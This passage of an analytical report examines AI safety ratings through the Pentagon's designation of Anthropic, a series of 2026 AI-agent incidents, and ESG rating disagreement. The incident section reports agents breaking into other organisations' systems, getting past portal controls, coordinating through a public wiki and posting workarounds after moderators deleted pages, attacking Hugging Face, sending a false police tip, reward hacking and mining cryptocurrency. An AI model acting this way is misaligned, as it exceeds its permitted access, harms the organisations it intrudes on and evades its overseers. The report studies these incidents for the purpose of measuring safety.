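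In a memo written the day before the formal designation, Michael gave other reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations, had turned hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later explained that the "approval role" meant phoning Anthropic for an exception to its limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that phone call in an emergency.

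Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task where mistakes could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

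Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reports. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who should set them. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government on that point, arguing that a supplier that can withhold or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

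The technical question was whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government dropped its claim to the contrary and argued that Anthropic could tamper with the next version. The Pentagon tests each new version, but testing can miss a rare fault. But that problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

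### What the designation does

The Pentagon can decline to buy from Anthropic without any designation. A designation also lets it restrict what its contractors and their subcontractors use. Hegseth relied on two laws:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

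Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them there if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The restriction applies to work done to perform the contract. For example, an engineering firm that uses Claude to write software for a military drone and to draft job adverts might have to remove Claude from the drone project. Whether it could keep using Claude for the adverts would depend on the circumstances.

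Lawyers disagree about how far the ban already reaches. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nonetheless advises defence contractors to treat the ban as active, so a cautious contractor may drop Claude even where the law doesn't require it.

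### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with the company.

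On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks, even with what he called "noble intentions". The court relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

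The two rulings' interpretations of the law are compatible, since only section 3252 requires an adversary. But they conflict on why the government acted. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin found that it was punishing the company for its speech. Lin's finding fits Michael's memo better, because Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. The appeals court also deferred more to the government, asking only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable.

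Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A limited search found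 no decision by December 2026, so the FASCSA designation remains in force while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation.

### What Anthropic lost

Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security moved to stop using Claude within days of Trump's order. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

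Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the estimate in court. Lin's March order prevented much of the damage, and the actual loss is unclear. The Pentagon agreement itself was worth at most $200 million over two years, about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The larger threat was that other customers would leave, and Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus of reputational harm however the litigation ends.

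The government also kept using Anthropic's models while calling the company a risk, evidently because it wanted their capabilities. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used them in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. In April, while the dispute was in court, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual cybersecurity skills.

### Defence work and safety grades

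In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The table compares the four developers' safety ratings with what happened next. The winter grades were the latest available when Hegseth designated Anthropic.

| Company | Pentagon work in 2026 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | excluded in March | C+ | C+ | 34% |
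| OpenAI | announced a new deal in February | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google | Gemini available on the Pentagon's AI platform | C | C | 20% |
| xAI | Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join the platform | D | F | 16% |

Hegseth welcomed Grok around the time it was producing the sexualised images that the index's reviewers later criticised. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

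A random choice among the four companies would have excluded the top-ranked one a quarter of the time, so the table alone doesn't show that the Pentagon dislikes high grades. The negotiating record is stronger evidence, and it shows that the Pentagon objected to a use restriction. The institute's reviewers, by contrast, credited Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and criticised the military work it did accept.

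If a safety rating gives higher grades to suppliers that limit how their AI is used, a high grade can't attract a buyer that wants fewer limits. Such a buyer could even use the grades to decide which suppliers to avoid. Restrictions on surveillance and weapons protect many people who have no part in the purchase, so their safety affects the deal only if the law requires it or the buyer or supplier insists on it.

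The Pentagon and safety raters still share some aims. The Pentagon worries about hidden changes to models and unpredictable failures, so it could use a rating that measured resistance to tampering or reliability under pressure. An overall grade is less useful to the Pentagon because it also covers limits on military use.

The penalty could also affect how other developers behave. Seventeen former national security officials warned that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic could afford to refuse. But if Larkfield earned 40% of its revenue from defence contractors, refusing might bankrupt it, so it would probably drop its restrictions or never adopt them.

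One dispute can't show how governments treat safer suppliers. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years, so its attitude depended partly on who was in charge. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei told staff that the company's support for AI regulation had counted against it. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". If OpenAI obtained real limits, the Pentagon may have objected more to how Anthropic defended its restrictions than to the restrictions themselves. A better test would be how the Pentagon treated another developer that insisted on the same two limits without a public argument.

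### What government buyers ask suppliers to prove

Before the dispute, federal checks on Claude mostly concerned security and performance. The government authorised Claude to handle sensitive unclassified data in June 2025, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. Hegseth's January memo added a legal condition, the "any lawful use" clause, which a supplier can meet without proving anything about safety.

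Civilian agencies work under broader rules. In guidance from April 2025, the White House told them to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. An executive order from July requires the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In follow-up guidance that December, the White House told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, the kind of policy that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax.

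A limited search found no federal purchasing rule that refers to an outside safety rating. An agency could therefore follow the rules and buy from xAI without considering its F safety rating.

The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI ask suppliers for more evidence of safety. For high-risk systems, the 2025 version requires the supplier to run a risk management process, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The clauses are voluntary, and they rely on evidence about the particular system rather than a grade for its developer. They are based on the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a targeting system bought by a defence ministry.

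## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the ratings

In the months after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its July grades, developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. These incidents are a first rough test of whether the grades predict harm. On a simple count, the grades fail badly, because the four companies with the highest grades are the only ones known to have had such incidents.

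### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all acknowledged incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. The other three companies blamed misconfigured tests that left their models connected to the internet.

- OpenAI, by June: agents used a German wiki as a message board, and one posted a workaround after moderators began deleting the pages. Outside researchers made this public in September. OpenAI had apparently known and decided not to disclose it, Fortune (2026) reports.
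- OpenAI, June: an agent got past the controls on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Nobody found patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*.
- OpenAI, July: about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July.
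- Anthropic, from April: its models breached three organisations, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.
- Meta, disclosed in August: a model changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident after a press report, and blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm. It has not named the company affected.
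- Google: its models entered the systems of three companies.

More cases emerged in the autumn. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October that one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter had caught it.

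A company may be slow to disclose an incident because weak monitoring delayed its discovery, or because the company wasn't candid once it knew. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, but Anthropic didn't find out until 28 September. It told the police nine days later, so most of the delay came from weak monitoring.

The Hugging Face case is less clear because accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's own security alert on 19 July led it to connect its agents to the breach the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI also admits that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The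 leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

The table compares the disclosed cases with the July grades. The last column gives examples of other harms and security failures that the institute has recorded.

| Company | Grade | Known agent cases in other organisations' systems | Other harms and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | three organisations, then a fourth incident | reported link to a strike on a school |
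| OpenAI | C | Hugging Face, Medicare and others; over 100 organisations notified | lawsuits over deaths |
| Google DeepMind | C | three companies | lawsuits over suicides |
| Meta | D+ | one company | $375 million penalty in a child safety case |
| Z.ai | D- | none known | Chinese agency accused it of collecting user data without permission |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | none known | agent misused Alibaba's own computers |
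| xAI | F | none known | mass production of sexualised images |
| DeepSeek | F | none known | exposed more than a million records |
| Mistral | F | none known | hackers stole its source code |

If the known cases had fallen on four of the nine companies at random, the chance of those being exactly the top four would have been 1 in 126, so the pattern needs an explanation.

### Why high grades and incidents go together

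The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

disclosed incidents = agent hours × incidents per hour × share detected × share disclosed

A safety rating should mainly predict incidents per hour. The number of published incidents also depends on how much a company runs its agents, how hard it looks for problems and how much it publishes, and the leading companies probably do more of all three.

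Capability also affects incidents per hour. If a misconfigured test leaves a weak model connected to the internet, the model may be unable to break into anything. A stronger model in the same test could do serious damage, even if both developers were equally careless.

The index's scoring also contributes to the pattern. Developers earn credit for testing their models' hacking skills, and OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment partly because it ran a broader set of tests. The Hugging Face attack began during a hacking test, so a developer that never ran such tests couldn't have had that accident, but would have received a lower grade.

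Detection by developers matters because victims often don't notice intrusions. India's cybersecurity agency warned on 15 October that AI agents had entered Indian organisations' systems during developers' research and that none of the organisations had detected it, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. The developers found the intrusions in internal reviews and reported them voluntarily, so a developer that did no review would have had nothing to report.

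Disclosure is incomplete even at OpenAI. The company told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure counts OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The public had heard of only 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), or 27, according to HCC's Dutch report *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*, so about two thirds were not public. After the wiki episode, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

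Suppose two developers' agents each cause one incident per million hours. The first developer runs its agents for 50 million hours, detects 60% of the incidents and discloses 35% of those, so the public hears of about 10. The second runs its agents for 5 million hours, detects 20% and discloses 10% of those. The public hears of 0.1 incidents on average from the second developer, so there is about a 90% chance that it hears of none. Even if the second developer's agents caused incidents at ten times the rate, that chance would still be 37%.

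This explanation answers the objection that less safe companies get higher grades, but it gives no reason to trust the grades, because the same pattern would appear if they measured only a company's size and openness. Incident records also can't test the grades if a rater can explain away any result.

The incidents also did damage, whatever their rate per hour. Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks dealing with the attack, according to HCC's account of the complaint. A grade for safety practices doesn't measure how capable a developer's agents are, yet a bystander has more reason to fear a careful developer with very capable agents than a careless one whose agents can barely use a browser.

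Some details in the index fit the incidents better than the overall grades do. The institute had told OpenAI to assess risks before using models widely inside the company, and the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had built only for internal research. The indicator for monitoring models during internal use is part of the Existential Safety domain, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic got more than a D+. But most of the companies with no known cases got an F in that domain, so its grades don't separate the companies correctly either.

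### What silence from the others means

A low-graded company's record can depend on whether a single incident is detected and published, as Alibaba Cloud's does. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and used Alibaba's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper. If either had not happened, Alibaba's record would look as clean as Mistral's.

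Outsiders can't tell whether a company with no known incidents is careful, runs few agents, has missed incidents or has kept quiet about them.

For some intrusions, the developer of the AI has not been named. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the Indian agency named neither the developers nor the victims, although the agents had read personal and confidential records. It also describes a criminal campaign in September in which attackers used AI to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries. In December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Any of these cases could involve a model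 from a low-graded company. If criminals download a model and run it themselves, as the gang did with Larkfield's, the developer may have no record of its use.

Harms that outsiders can observe make the low-graded companies look worse. In one 24-hour period, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive images of people every hour on the social network X. xAI first blamed its users, then announced restrictions on 15 January, but journalists found that people could still make such images with the separate Grok app. Grok posted the images publicly, so researchers could count them without relying on what xAI disclosed.

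Outsiders also discovered DeepSeek's worst known security failure. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chats and access keys. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied.

These examples fit the grades, but others don't. Meta and Google, for example, have higher grades but also serious cases involving children. Comparing a million leaked records with a suicide or a breached server also requires judging which is worse, and no rater has set out in advance how to do that.

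### Giving every model the same test

Evaluators can avoid the problem of disclosure by testing all the models themselves. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's AI standards centre reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. This is consistent with DeepSeek's F grade. The US government sees DeepSeek as a strategic rival, so it would be valuable for another country's institute to repeat the tests.

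In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, only partly match the July grades. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7 (62.8% of the time against 50.9%), although Google has a C and xAI an F. Newer Google models came first on a different test, which measures resistance to hidden instructions.

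OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of the Hugging Face attack, because its agents were looking for answers to their test. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate in the tracker, 0.8%. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since July. But the attack came mainly from an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, which an outside test of released products would not have covered.

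### A test that would settle the question

A fair test of the grades needs common reporting rules, severity classes, a measure of use, grades fixed beforehand and enough companies.

Common rules would first have to define an incident. OpenAI's record could be counted as one major breach, more than 80 losses of control or more than 100 notified organisations. The rules would also have to specify who is responsible when an outside tester makes the mistake, as in Meta's case. OpenAI has described similar errors in outside evaluations of its own models.

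Developers should report to one independent body by a fixed deadline, and an outside reviewer with a broad remit should search their logs for incidents they missed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research but limited their review to about the week of the breach. According to Fortune, the review excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

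The White House accord of 29 September could provide a starting point. Its signatories agreed to outside assessments and regular meetings on safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. But the accord is voluntary, and only five of the nine graded companies signed it. None of the four that didn't sign has a known case, so reports from them would be especially informative.

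Severity classes would stop a spam message from counting as much as a major breach. Five might be enough:

1. An agent contacts outsiders without permission but has no real effect, as with the false police tip.
2. It reads non-public information, as on the Medicare portal.
3. It changes or disrupts a service. OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of free software, which had to suspend new registrations.
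4. It takes control of another organisation's systems, as at Hugging Face.
5. Its actions injure or kill someone.

Researchers would compare companies within each class. If they combined the classes into one score, they would have to choose the weights before seeing the data, so that they could not pick weights that favoured a particular company.

Dividing incidents by agent hours or by users can reverse a ranking. The three developers in the table, including Larkfield, are invented.

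| Developer | Grade | Incidents in a year | Agent hours | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | B | 30 | 100 million | 0.3 |
| Ashdown | C | 12 | 20 million | 0.6 |
| Merrow | D | 5 | 2 million | 2.5 |

The company with the best grade had the most incidents but the fewest per hour of use, and ranking the companies by incidents per hour gives exactly the same order as their grades. AI Central makes a related complaint that news coverage reports the incidents but not the far larger amount of use in which nothing goes wrong.

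However, some agent hours are riskier than others. Suppose that 28 of Larkfield's incidents happened during 2 million hours of hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Its rate would be 14 per million hours in those tests and only about 0.02 in ordinary use. If Merrow ran no hacking tests, Larkfield's rate in ordinary use would be less than a hundredth of Merrow's. Customers would care most about that comparison, while organisations affected by the incidents would care more about Larkfield's total of 30.

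The grades must also come before the incidents they are meant to predict. The July grades nearly meet this condition, because some of the incidents had already happened but reviewers hadn't heard of them. Once reviewers lower a company's grade for an incident, that incident can no longer be used to test the grade. The institute could publish its next edition with a forecast of which companies will have the lowest incident rates in each class, then leave the grades unchanged for a year.

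The hardest condition to meet is having enough companies. Three developers would line up in the predicted order one time in six by chance. Researchers would need about 47 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.4 between grades and incident rates. Few companies train leading models, so a rater would also have to grade many smaller developers, or the firms that build agents on other companies' models.

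Researchers could also follow the same companies over several editions and check whether a company's incident rate falls after its grade rises. Four editions covering nine companies would give 36 observations, but these would provide less information than observations of 36 separate companies, because a company's results are similar from one year to the next.

### How others reacted

The July grades were still the latest on 2 December, so any buyer who consulted the index that autumn saw a C grade for OpenAI and no mention of Hugging Face.

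Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after its disclosures. On 18 November, more than two months after the fourth incident became public, the company sold shares above the price range it had first proposed. The incidents may still have affected what investors paid, since the shares might have sold for more without them. Insurers and customers usually change their terms in private, so an insurer such as Testudo could have started charging OpenAI's customers more without outsiders noticing.

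OpenAI changed its practices without being prompted by a rating. It restricted access to the model mainly responsible for the attack, delayed training runs, tightened its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI admitted its role, so embarrassment and fear of legal action may have contributed as much to these changes as OpenAI's own alarm.

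The strongest outside reaction came from California, which subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

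California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI's penalty could depend on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 reported losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. But the state also alleges that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, and counting each of those would raise the penalty to $44 million per defendant. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

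## ESG ratings as a comparison

Too few companies have AI safety grades to test whether the grades predict harm, even with complete incident records. ESG raters cover thousands of companies, and the first started in 1983, so researchers have had enough data to check whether investors act on an ESG rating, whether the company then changes, and whether a good score means less harm.

### How raters build an ESG score

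A rater first chooses which issues to cover, such as pollution, workers' safety and the independence of the board. It then decides how to measure each one. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, *Aggregate Confusion*, 2022). Finally, the rater gives each issue a weight and adds up the weighted scores.

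Each choice can change the result. Suppose a rater gives Larkfield 80 out of 100 for privacy, 50 for energy use and 60 for its board, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. Its overall score is 65. The table shows how the score would change if another rater made one choice differently.

| Rater's choice | Larkfield's score |
|---|---|
| judges privacy by written policies (80), as above | 65 |
| judges privacy by past data leaks (30) | 45 |
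| leaves out energy use | 71 |
| uses weights of 30%, 35% and 35% | 62.5 |

Most raters also adjust for industry. MSCI, one of the largest, weights issues differently for each industry and grades each company against others in the same business. An oil company that does better than other oil companies can therefore get a better grade than a software company that pollutes far less.

MSCI's main rating measures how well a company manages risks to its own finances. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The ESG Mirage* (2021) reported that MSCI had upgraded McDonald's, although the company's emissions had risen to about 54 million tonnes in 2019, more than Portugal's. MSCI had dropped carbon emissions from the calculation because it judged that climate change posed no material risk to McDonald's profits. Such a rating may suit an investor who cares only about returns, but someone who wants to avoid heavy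 polluters could easily misread the upgrade.

Raters could treat AI safety the same way. When Lee and colleagues matched AI issues to standard ESG topics, they placed AI safety under "customer and community", as a possible risk to a company's reputation. On that view, a rater would count the fraud against Larkfield's pensioners only if people blamed Larkfield for it.

### Why ESG raters disagree

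Berg and colleagues compared the scores that six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. On governance alone, the average was only 0.30. People sometimes quote a higher average, 0.61, which MIT Sloan reported from an early draft that covered five raters and left out MSCI.

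Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will default, using financial accounts that follow mature standards. ESG raters have no such shared target, and Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects them to keep disagreeing for this reason. Raters can agree and still be wrong, however, as the credit raters were about mortgage securities before 2008.

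To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon took the ratings apart:

1. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories.
2. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, to get that rater's score for each company in that category.
3. They used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave each category. The ratings they rebuilt this way matched the originals with an accuracy of 79% to 99%.
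4. They compared the rebuilt ratings and worked out how much of the difference came from each source.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings, the choice of issues for 38%, and weights for only 6%. An investor can change a rater's weights in a spreadsheet, but this would remove little of the disagreement. If two raters reach opposite conclusions about the same company's labour practices, the investor has to find out which is right.

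The split depends on how the researchers sorted the indicators. They treated staff turnover and court cases, for example, as two measures of one issue. If they had counted only identical indicators as the same issue, they would have attributed all the disagreement to the choice of issues, because the raters had no indicators in common. Their main result still held when they used categories from an accounting standards body, and again when they used data from 2017.

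They also found a "rater effect": a company that does well with a rater in one category tends to do well with that rater in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which company and category the rater was scoring. An analyst who already admires a company may give it the benefit of the doubt. The effect could also come from how agencies organise their work.

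Disagreement weakens the incentive to improve. A company that gets an A from one rater and a D from another doesn't know what to fix, and may decide to do nothing. Disagreement also makes it harder for researchers to detect real effects. If a rating is a mixture of true performance and random error, a study that relates the rating to share prices will find too small an effect:

measured effect = true effect × (variance of true performance ÷ variance of the rating)

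If two raters make independent errors of the same size, the fraction in brackets equals the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.54, a study would find only about half of the true effect. If the raters also share errors, the true effect could be even larger.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that ESG scores contain a signal despite the noise, especially about share returns. They oppose making all raters use one method, because that would entrench an imperfect measure, let companies learn to manipulate it and remove the reason to look for a better one. This is also a good argument against a single official AI safety rating, at least until somebody shows that one of the existing methods works.

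### How closely AI raters agree

Three AI raters produced scores at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter grades on 8 November 2025. SaferAI's study of twelve companies took account of framework revisions from that August and September. In December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which it runs with researchers at other universities.

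Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from how they obtained their training data to how people use the finished model. The average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Some of that fall may be due to stricter scoring, because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

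The companies' rankings have also been unstable. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

All three raters cover five of the same companies. The institute's scores are grade points, where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | SaferAI | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | 35 |
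| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | 41 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 14 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | 31 |

Because the scales differ, the simplest comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order):

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The calculation for the institute and SaferAI starts with the ranks.

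| Company | Institute's rank | SaferAI's rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.80 for the institute and the transparency index, and 0.70 for SaferAI and the transparency index.

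Five companies are far too few to show that these figures are better than the ESG average of 0.54. Two raters who ordered five companies at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also used ordinary correlation, which takes account of the gaps between scores. The ordinary correlation between the institute's and SaferAI's scores is 0.83, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.99. For two ESG raters with a correlation of 0.54 across 924 companies, the range is only about 0.49 to 0.58.

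The rank correlation between the Future of Life Institute's winter grades and SaferAI's ratings would have risen from 0.70 to 0.90 if xAI and Meta had swapped places. xAI finished only 0.07 points ahead of Meta. It had answered the institute's survey and Meta had not, and that indicator alone could have been worth about 0.07 points. The two companies did swap places in the institute's summer edition, after Meta had answered the survey and xAI had not.

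The raters are also not independent. The institute borrows from SaferAI, but this probably did little to produce the agreement, since frameworks are only one of the institute's six domains. If we remove that domain and average the other five winter letter grades, the top three companies stay in the same order, and xAI and Meta tie. A larger worry is that all three raters read many of the same company documents.

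In the borrowed domain, the institute's reviewers and SaferAI started from the same criteria and much of the same evidence, so any disagreement must come mostly from judgement or weights. In winter, the reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+, the same grade as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20%, far below the other two and one percentage point below Meta. Stelling and colleagues had marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the reviewers may have minded less. So AI raters, like ESG raters, can disagree a lot even when they set out to measure the same thing.

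The raters also disagree about transparency. The institute gave xAI a C for Information Sharing in winter, level with Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. On Stanford's transparency index, xAI scored 14, Meta 31 and Google 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. The institute gives credit for publishing a model's standing instructions, for answering the survey and for leaders who talk openly about extreme risks, but it doesn't score training data. The raters may also have looked at different models, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Grok 3, and xAI had released Grok 4 that July. Across the seven companies both cover, the rank correlation between Information Sharing grades and transparency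 scores is about 0.63.

The institute's grades may also show a rater effect, in which a reviewer's good impression of a company in one domain raises its grades in others. In winter, Anthropic got the best grade in every domain, or tied for it. Anthropic may really be more careful in every area, but some reviewers grade several domains, so a rater effect could have contributed. The institute could check by comparing the grades of reviewers who saw only one domain with those of reviewers who saw several.

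The raters agree more on what companies should do than on how they rank. The institute told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable, and SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company would get much the same advice from both, even if it ranked third with one and fifth with the other.

### Whether money follows ESG ratings

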